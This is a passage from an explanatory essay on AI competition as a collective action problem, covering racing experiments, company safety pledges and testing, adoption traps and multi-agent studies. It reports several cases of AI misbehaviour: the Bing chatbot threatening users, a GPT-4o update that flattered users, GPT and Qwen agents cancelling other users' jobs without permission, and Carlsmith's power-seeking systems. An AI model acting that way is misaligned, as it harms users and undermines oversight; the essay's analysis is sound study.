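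Instructions had a much larger effect. The researchers told some models how cautious or risk-seeking the executive they represented was, on a six-level scale. Going from the most cautious level to the most daring raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to racing, though the two results aren't directly comparable, because a personal trait is not an instruction about how to play. If companies let AI agents make decisions in a real race, what they tell the agents about risk could matter more than which model they use.

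Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5 nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4 nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither showed the steady rise that the evolutionary model would suggest, but this is not a fair test of that model, because adding players also changed what safe companies earned. The companies share a fixed income of 4 per round, so three safe companies each earn 0.33 after paying for precautions, while five each lose 0.2.

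### From players to companies

A £2 prize gives people little reason to think hard. Executives deciding how to develop AI have far more at stake, as well as advisers and months to consider the decision, so they might respond to the size of the risk much more than the participants did. However, they would first have to estimate the risk, whereas every participant knew the maximum risk exactly. Companies can disagree about whether the chance of a disaster is 1 percent or 50 percent, and each can choose the estimate that suits it.

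In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the player who had it, which probably understates the conflict between companies. If either player's setback wiped out both, and the two risks were independent, two unsafe players would each expect 68(1 − p)² instead of 68(1 − p). Mutual safety would then be better above a risk of about 7 percent instead of 13. Racing against a safe rival would still be the better choice up to 51 percent, because the racer faces the same risk as before. The game would therefore be a prisoner's dilemma over a wider range of risks. Companies would have more reason to want an agreement on safety, though the shared danger would not give them more reason to hold back without one.

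The game also didn't include harm to outsiders. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two unsafe players expect 61.2 each and two safe players get 59, so the pair gains 4.4 in total by racing, but causes an average of 0.2 setbacks per race. If each setback did more than 22 units of harm to outsiders, less than a quarter of the prize, the race would do more harm than good, and the players would still prefer it.

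The participants could not talk to each other, make agreements or call in a referee, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well these would work. They did see their rival's move after every round. Companies see each other's products but not most of the work behind them, so they may respond to shortcuts a rival has not taken. In the published version of *To regulate or not*, Han and his co-authors warn that believing there is a race can start one.

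## Competition between AI companies, 2022 to early 2026

The players in these experiments chose between buttons marked "safe" and "unsafe". AI companies make no such explicit choice, so the evidence that competition makes them less careful comes from when they launched their products, how long they tested them, and what they promised to do if a rival was careless.

### The launches that followed ChatGPT

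When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google had already developed a chatbot called LaMDA but had kept it from the public. In December Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", because wrong answers could damage its reputation. On February 6, 2023, Google announced a public chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the race was starting that day.

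The Bing chatbot soon threatened some users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. A user in India had complained about its rudeness on Microsoft's support forum in November. Microsoft responded to the bad publicity by limiting the length of conversations. Bloomberg reported that a Google employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar", and that an executive overruled colleagues who had judged it wasn't ready.

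Google's decision to move faster is good evidence that competition can overcome caution. A rival had released a chatbot that people liked, while chatbots had not become noticeably safer between December and February. Still, Google had held back largely to protect its reputation, the harm Bard did came mostly from getting facts wrong, and many users were glad to have it.

Anthropic had also held back its chatbot, Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) dates Claude's launch to March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's. By waiting, Anthropic lost the chance to release first, and it did not prevent a race.

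OpenAI took more time with its next model, GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and improving it before releasing it on March 14, 2023. In its account of the model's risks, OpenAI wrote that it worried about companies racing and lowering their safety standards. It had asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up the race, and they suggested delaying the launch by another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

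### The pause letter of March 2023

Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

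No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may, for its own reasons, have done part of what the letter asked. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. The same month Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, which he had registered about two weeks before the letter appeared.

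The companies did make some promises during those six months. In July, seven of them told the White House that they would test their models before release. On September 19, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause under certain conditions.

That September, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said many corporate leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause but could not stop alone. If they meant it, they were in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But they risked nothing by saying this to a man campaigning for a pause, and others in the industry said openly that the letter exaggerated the danger.

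The letter was also a poor test of whether the companies would cooperate. The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 were giving up the same experiments they asked their colleagues to give up. In 2023 most of the signatories were not doing the work they wanted paused, and a laboratory that wanted to stop had no way to check whether the others had stopped.

### Shorter tests

The best-documented cases of hurried testing involve OpenAI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The company had presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference.

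In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

This explanation is plausible up to a point. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its rules for dangerous capabilities, that it could now improve models more often with less training, and so needed tests that could keep up. A small update may not need six months of testing. But OpenAI also chose how often to release models, and automated tests mostly look for problems that someone has already thought of.

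Other companies published their results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. The companies may have done the tests on time, but people were using the models before outsiders could check the tests.

Hurry was not the only problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. It admitted that some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it released the update because the users who tried it liked it. More time would not have helped much, since the testers had already noticed something wrong. OpenAI gave more weight to the update's popularity than to the testers' concerns, which a company might do even without a close rival.

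### Safety spending, delays and a "race to the top"

Companies have also put themselves at a disadvantage for the sake of safety. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, for the second time that summer, to run more safety tests. A company can't recall such a model once people have copied it. OpenAI released the model in August, after Chinese companies had released strong free models.

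In May 2025 Anthropic added filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. An early version had raised the cost of running a model by about 24 percent. Anthropic had promised such protection in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of that policy, believes the company would not have become so good at blocking these requests without the promise. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the public goal got many departments with other priorities to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

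OpenAI made its largest promise of safety spending in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, had resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

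Anthropic hoped to start what it calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed some of this influence in its 2025 framework, noting that two of its new kinds of safety report parallel Anthropic's.

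Competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. But the practices that spread most easily were policies, reports and filters, which a company can adopt without falling far behind. Keeping a promise to stop development could leave a company far behind, and both OpenAI and Anthropic added exceptions to their commitments in case rivals were careless.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

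OpenAI promised in its 2025 framework not to release a model with "High" capability in certain dangerous fields until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a model reached the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

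A section called "Marginal risk" makes an exception. If another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it may lower them only if it:

- judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to prove it

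Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the company's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released such a system. The company attached much stricter conditions to this than the quoted line alone suggests.

These conditions still have a weakness. Suppose a rival's unguarded model creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster. Terrorists who can use that model gain little from a second one, so another company that drops its safeguards might add only one percentage point. If five more companies each decided that one point was not a meaningful increase, together they would raise the risk to 15 percent. The third condition limits the damage, but it ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful company.

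The clause resembles tit-for-tat, since OpenAI keeps its safeguards until a rival defects. But tit-for-tat works because retaliation hurts the defector. If OpenAI weakened its protection against biological weapons, the public would suffer most of the harm, and the careless rival would have no new reason to improve.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise was more demanding. In a passage from 2023 that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. A footnote allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund show that Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, after which it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to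 reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the promise. It wrote in the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

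The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps its existing safeguards and has promised regular reports on the risks of its models. Whether it will delay a very capable model depends on its rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
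| All the relevant rivals have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that costs no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and some rivals are careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic says it would hold back if its rivals did, which is unusually direct evidence about a company's preferences. That preference would put it in a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every competitor close to building such a model, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell. It also decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, so the promise has little force unless someone develops a way to verify what other companies are doing.

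Anthropic's leaders gave somewhat different reasons for the change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. Karnofsky writes that the main reason was to correct flaws in the old policy's design. Under the old rules, he says, Anthropic might have had to stop development if it concluded that a model had crossed certain thresholds, so its staff felt great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable judgements, but the old rules gave the company a reason not to look very hard for danger.

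Karnofsky also rejects the official policy's description. He does not see the race as a coordination problem, and believes that some companies near the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In an October 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that many of those involved don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them. If he is right, Anthropic may be in a stag hunt while some of its rivals are in a deadlock, and assurances from Anthropic would not persuade those rivals to stop.

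The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change to the policy at first, partly because other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep. But they argue that if this really is a collective action problem, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation.

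### The developer's dilemma

Someone who works for an AI company can face a similar problem. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes a developer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting it would make the tool perform worse. The developer tells the managers, who may ignore the complaint or threaten to replace the developer. Strümke and colleagues based the example on conversations with developers who had approached them at conferences to ask whether to risk their jobs.

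They argue that the tragedy of the commons is the wrong comparison for the developer's problem. Hardin's herdsmen all want the same thing from a shared pasture, and ruin it by taking too much. The developer's problem involves three parties who want different things. Society wants ethical AI, the company wants to profit and survive, and the developer wants to keep a job but is also a member of society. The developer mainly needs protection from an employer, and isn't using up a shared resource.

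Their definition of a social dilemma is therefore looser than Dawes's. They require only that society would be best off if everyone behaved in a certain way, and that individuals would lose too much by doing so. Dawes also requires that the people making the choice would all be better off if they all cooperated. The developers might meet that condition. A developer who refuses alone loses the job and a replacement finishes the tool, but if every qualified developer refused, the company could not replace them and they would all keep their jobs.

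Strümke and colleagues recommend a professional code for AI developers like the ones in medicine. A doctor can refuse to do something unethical partly because any other doctor should refuse too. They think a code would also solve the problem between companies, since no company could gain from unethical work if nobody would do it. They still want laws, but expect them to arrive late and leave gaps.

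Medical codes work partly because doctors need a licence and can lose it, whereas nobody needs a licence to train a neural network. Doctors also agree fairly well on what counts as serious misconduct, while AI researchers disagree about whether building more capable models is wrong at all. A code for AI researchers could more easily forbid hiding test results than working on the next model.

Leading AI researchers are also harder to replace than the developer in the example. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. But they often stand to lose money. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them, and said it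 had never taken anyone's shares back. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop its staff from raising safety concerns, though this does not necessarily protect staff who refuse to do the work.

Employees can be powerful when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within five days. The employees had a job offer and a planned sale of their shares to protect, so their private interests aligned with their common interest. Refusing to build a dangerous model would put those interests in conflict.

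### The objection that beliefs drive the race

All of this assumes that racing benefits those who race. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three games, including an ordinary arms race and what she calls a "suicide race". In the arms race, a side loses 1 by building weapons, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. Building is then the better choice whatever the other side does. In the suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, so nobody has a reason to build, whether or not others might.

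Her third game lies between these two. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone loses everything, and otherwise the ordinary arms race goes ahead. These are the average payoffs.

| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't build | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −10, B gets −1 |
| A builds | A gets −1, B gets −10 | A gets −6, B gets −6 |

This is a stag hunt. With the same stakes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and a stag hunt when it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, neither side should build, even if the other does. Grace says she made up the numbers, but they show that an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

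She adds that racing may be a mistake even against a rival who is racing. In one of her models, a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first, but half of that safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. The example assumes only a 7 percent chance of doom if nobody makes AI safe, and that the rival would make somewhat worse use of winning. The player still does best by working only on safety, because a safer win for the rival is better than an unsafe win of their own.

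If Grace is right, executives who race either think the risk is low or value the benefits very highly, and they need better evidence or different values more than they need a treaty. She compares holding back to not eating sand, which people everywhere do without an agreement because hardly anyone wants to eat it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, even though the other cities' haste doesn't show that the horses contain treasure.

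### Why a company might race anyway

One reply is that companies disagree about the risk. Those that think it is low will race, and a more worried company must decide what to do when others are already racing. In Grace's third game, the worried company should build too, although it would have preferred that nobody did. Even if it thought the others might hold back, it would need to be at least 80 percent sure that they would before holding back itself.

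A single company may also add only a little to the danger. Suppose there are five companies, and each one that races adds a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every company would lose 10. The winner gets a prize worth 2, and all racers are equally likely to win. If all five race, each can expect to gain 0.4 from the prize and lose 1 from the danger, for a total of −0.6. A company that drops out while the other four race can expect −0.8, because it gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the danger from the others. A company that races alone can expect 1.8. Each company does better by racing whatever the others do, yet all five would be better off if they all stopped.

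So a race can be a social dilemma even if a catastrophe would destroy everyone who took part. Grace's argument is strongest if one company could create most of the danger alone. If a company racing alone caused a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, it would expect to lose 2.5 to win a prize of 2, so it would do better to hold back as long as the others did.

People in AI companies also have personal incentives to race. An executive who slows down may lose the job to someone who won't, and an engineer's shares gain value years before any catastrophe. These incentives can make racing worthwhile for decision-makers even if it is bad for the company. They may also affect beliefs, since someone whose fortune depends on AI has a reason to think the risk is small. That makes it hard to separate the two explanations by asking people what they believe.

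In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". If that outcome meant losing everything, the competition would be a prisoner's dilemma in Grace's model, though a different value for the prize could easily change the result.

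### Evidence that would separate beliefs from incentives

If competition keeps companies from being as careful as they would like, one would expect them to be more careful when they are well ahead. OpenAI fits this pattern. It spent more than six months testing GPT-4, when no rival had released anything as good. By 2025, when several rivals were close, some of its testers had only days. But GPT-4's capabilities were also newer than those of most later models, which may explain some of the difference. A fairer comparison would look at models whose capabilities were equally new when released, but whose developers had different leads over their rivals.

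Companies trapped in a social dilemma should also welcome laws that slow all of them equally. AI companies' record on this was mixed up to early 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety plans from every large developer doing business in the state. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against strict AI laws. After SB 1047 was amended, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it supported a milder California law.

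The opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against the idea that all the companies wanted someone to stop them, because the bill would have covered their American rivals too. But it isn't decisive, since OpenAI said that it preferred federal rules, and a company can want a slower race and still think a particular bill is badly written or would help China. Semafor reports that by January 2026, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

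A better test would be an agreement to slow down that took effect only once every leading company had signed and inspectors could check compliance. The Montreal Protocol used a similar rule so that the first countries to join did not act alone. A company that wanted a general slowdown but feared falling behind if it stopped alone would risk little by signing, while one that thought the danger was small, or wanted the benefits soon, would refuse. Competition law might prevent companies from making such an agreement on their own, so a government would probably have to offer it, and none had done so by early 2026.

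## Users and firms that adopt AI, 2022 to 2026

The people and businesses that use AI are far too numerous to sign an agreement to slow down, as a handful of leading AI companies could in principle do. Most of these users don't think they are racing anyone. They adopt AI because it saves them time or money. Even so, each can have a good reason to adopt something that they would all be better off without.

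### Adopting because others have

The best measurements of this problem come from social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked active users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the students would want if the researchers also offered the other participants at their university money to leave. Finally, they asked what the students would pay, or want to receive, for all the participants to leave together. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out their choices.

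| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Leaving when the others had offers to leave too | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The last row shows that the average user would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok. The first row, which is how economists usually measure a product's value, suggests that TikTok was worth $55 to that user. The $79 gap between the two answers is roughly what it costs a student to be left out while the others stay. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product although they would be better off if nobody did. By this measure, 60 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users were in a trap. Students who didn't use TikTok disliked it even more. Including them raises the average payment for everyone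 to leave to $43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

The middle row helps show which game the students were in. In a stag hunt, they would leave willingly once the others did, but the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave, which looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. However, many of the students' friends would have stayed, since only about 60 percent of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow students. The sample also probably exaggerates how many people are trapped. About half of the active users refused to take part, and among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed.

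In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pressure in the use of AI. About 2,000 parents of teenagers said how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers used AI. They offered about $11 more, an increase of over 60 percent, at 80 percent use than at 20 percent.

The researchers also told some parents about a field experiment in which students who had used unrestricted AI scored nearly 20 percent lower on quantitative reasoning when they later had to work without it. These parents became more pessimistic about AI's effects, but in the main experiment they offered about as much for the subscription as the others did. They were more likely to favor a ban, with 57 percent saying they would prefer that no students use AI, compared with 44 percent of parents who hadn't read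 the warning.

Parents pay more when other teenagers use AI, and fear of falling behind seems to explain this better than a belief that popularity is a sign of quality. Parents who were told that 80 percent of teenagers used AI and parents who were told that 40 percent did so did not differ significantly in how good they thought it was. In a smaller survey of 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if the child's peers did not. Those parents are in a stag hunt, so a school rule that they trust others to follow might be enough. About half of the parents in the main experiment did not want a ban, and they face no dilemma.

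### Firms that automate too much

Firms can feel similar pressure to replace employees with AI. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) point out that employees are also customers. A firm that lays people off keeps all the wages it saves, but it shares the lost sales with its competitors.

Suppose there are five firms, and replacing a worker saves a firm 3 but costs the industry 5 in sales, or 1 per firm. The firm gains 2 and its rivals lose 4 between them. If each firm replaces one worker, each saves 3 but loses 5 in sales. Each firm gains by replacing a worker whatever the others do, yet all five end up worse off than if none had.

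In the full model, each further job is harder to automate than the last. Let s be the wage cost that AI saves per job, ℓ the sales the industry loses per job, N the number of firms, and k how quickly the difficulty rises. Then:

Share of jobs each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N)/k

Share that would maximise their joint profits = (s − ℓ)/k

One of the paper's examples has seven firms. A worker costs 1 and AI costs 0.3, so s is 0.7. Laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is 0.35. With k at 1, each firm automates 65 percent of its jobs, though 35 percent would be best for all of them. Automation adds about 0.06 of a wage per job to profits at 35 percent, but less than 0.02 at 65 percent. The firms are still slightly better off at 65 percent than with no automation, so they have a reason to want a limit but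 not a ban.

The gap grows with the number of firms. A monopolist has no gap because it bears the whole loss of sales. A universal basic income or a tax on profits does not close the gap, since neither changes what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. A tax on each automated job would close it if the tax equalled the loss that falls on rivals, which is 0.3 in this example.

The gap of 30 percentage points depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half of their income on their own industry's products. That might be true of a whole economy, but employees of a call centre buy little from the companies it serves. If they spent 2 percent of their income on those companies' products, the gap would shrink to about 1 point. The rest of the loss would fall on other industries, and an agreement among these seven firms would not address it. The basic model also leaves out a benefit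 to customers. Because firms produce as much as before, weaker demand lowers prices for everyone who still has an income.

The effect reverses if laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, because they then spend more and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, since workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses. They cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to reach the same conclusion about AI within a year, but his remark does not show that he would have preferred a general limit on automation.

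### Work that nobody checks

People who use AI can also harm each other by not checking what it produces. Hila distinguishes five ways of using it. The most careful users accept a conclusion only after working through the reasoning themselves. Others develop ideas jointly with the AI, check its output before using it, or check only when much is at stake. The least careful accept whatever it produces. People move between these habits depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how tiresome checking is. Someone who mainly wants to get a lot done may drift towards accepting everything, because the output is fluent and usually right.

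A user who skips checking saves effort, but the errors spread into work that others rely on. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma without putting numbers on it, but proposes measuring a user's benefit as the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes. Suppose checking a report increases the work from one hour to two, and other people's errors make everyone's reports worse.

| | Others check | Others don't check |
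|---|---|---|
| You check (2 hours) | Quality 10, or 5 per hour | Quality 6, or 3 per hour |
| You don't check (1 hour) | Quality 9, or 9 per hour | Quality 4, or 4 per hour |

Not checking gives the better result per hour whatever the others do. But if nobody checks, everyone gets 4 per hour instead of 5.

Hila describes how a whole population could become locked into using AI output without checking it. The most trusting users stop checking first. They produce more, which makes careful colleagues look slow, so some of them stop too, and this puts more pressure on the rest. Meanwhile people get worse at judging the output, which makes it harder to start checking again, much as Butler's Erewhonians grew dependent on their machines. Hila thinks this could eventually break down if errors became so common that nobody could tell good work from bad.

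He describes two other stable outcomes. In one, a lasting minority of users keep checking, which prevents the habit of accepting everything from becoming universal. In the other, employers and other institutions require people to disclose their AI use and show where their information came from, and they audit the results.

Small groups may manage this by agreement. Hila adds a benefit from working the same way as everyone else, such as being able to use colleagues' files easily. If that benefit were worth 5 points in the table above, careful colleagues would get 10 each, and someone who stopped checking alone would get 9. The game would then be a stag hunt, and a team that agreed to check its work would have no reason to break the agreement. Hila offers no data on how many people check AI output or how much harm the errors do, so his model explains how lock-in could happen but is not evidence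 that it has.

People can also damage a shared source of knowledge by abandoning it. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) models users who choose between an AI system and an online forum. The forum becomes more useful as more people join, so everyone who leaves for the AI makes it worse for those who stay. The paper proves that if the AI's owner trains it in the most profitable way, users can end up worse off than they would be with only the forum.

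### Small risks that add up

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems that can plan and might seek power in ways their developers did not intend. He argues that any one decision to deploy such a system may add very little to the danger, but that these small risks accumulate over time and across many organisations.

If 1,000 companies each deploy a system with an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent. Suppose each company gains 1 by deploying, and every company would lose 100 if a catastrophe occurred. A company that deploys then adds at most 0.1 to its own expected loss, but if all of them deploy, each has an expected loss of 63. Carlsmith adds that the damage could come from the combined misbehaviour of many separate systems rather than from a single catastrophe.

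He compares this to climate change, where emitters also bear little of the harm they cause. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because an AI catastrophe could hurt the people responsible badly and at once. But this does little to deter them if each decision hardly changes the odds of a catastrophe. He also expects that even if most organisations are careful, some will be overconfident or reckless, and those that spend least on safety may build more powerful systems sooner. Many people will find it hard not to use a system that has performed well in tests and could help to end a pandemic or beat a business rival.

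The 63 percent figure holds only if the risks are independent, but many companies use copies of the same few models. If all 1,000 companies used one model with a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the total risk would stay at 0.1 percent. Only the developer's decision would then matter, and one company is much easier to regulate than 1,000. Carlsmith himself warns against relying too much on abstract models, and cites Askell and colleagues' example of drug companies, which compete to be first but don't usually neglect safety.

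### An agent for each user

Companies increasingly sell AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that agents loyal to one user could make collective action problems worse. People often hold back because they care about social norms or their reputation, but an agent that serves only its user's wishes may not. Software that buys up tickets for resale is an early example. Agents could also compete to commit first, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel so that the other driver has to swerve. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, also warn that competition may favour aggressive agents.

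The same book describes how agents could help. They could make promises that other agents can verify, which is difficult for people, and search many more possible agreements than human negotiators can. If users agreed to share information, their agents could spread cars across roads or run household appliances when green electricity is plentiful. Where a law already settles a dilemma, such as whether to pay in a shop, regulators could require every agent to obey it, so no company could win customers by selling an agent that cheats.

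*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when agents for different users share a scarce resource. It compared one agent that served every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. In one simulation, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers wanted their code tested and added to a project before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving other patients. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result.

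| | Claude Opus 5, one agent | Claude Opus 5, separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent | Claude Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The fourth simulation involved group food orders and travel bookings in which one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

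Selfishness explains little of this. With the computing budget, 66 percent of Sonnet 5's agents acted in groups of four, but only 10 percent did in groups of sixteen. Olson expected members of large groups to contribute less, but his free riders save themselves effort or money, whereas an agent that does nothing leaves its own user's jobs undone. In the group orders, agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often checked out before receiving it. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of the runs that had previously failed, compared with 46 percent when they reran them without the block.

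Better instructions also worked. At the clinic, telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the result to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, above the single agent's result. Such instructions would probably have helped much less if the agents had been in a prisoner's dilemma.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. The total value of the completed work was usually higher in runs where this happened, so this apparent defection may have helped the group at the expense of particular users. The single agent also did better for the group as a whole, but a user whose job it dropped might still prefer a separate agent.

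Agents can also fail together because they reason alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. This was not a social dilemma, because any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In groups that mixed agents and people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

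*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) reports more cooperation when people let autonomous agents choose for them in a game where the group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

### Adoption that harms no one

Most uses of AI probably create no dilemma. Someone who uses it to plan a holiday gets the benefit and puts up with any mistakes, without affecting anyone else. Map apps are a useful comparison. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated their social media experiment with these apps, the average user wanted to be paid to give them up, even if everyone else did too.

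Pressure from rivals does not prove there is a trap, either. If every accounting firm adopts AI and competition forces them to cut fees, the firms may wish none of them had started, but their clients gain, as customers do in the price war that Askell and colleagues describe.

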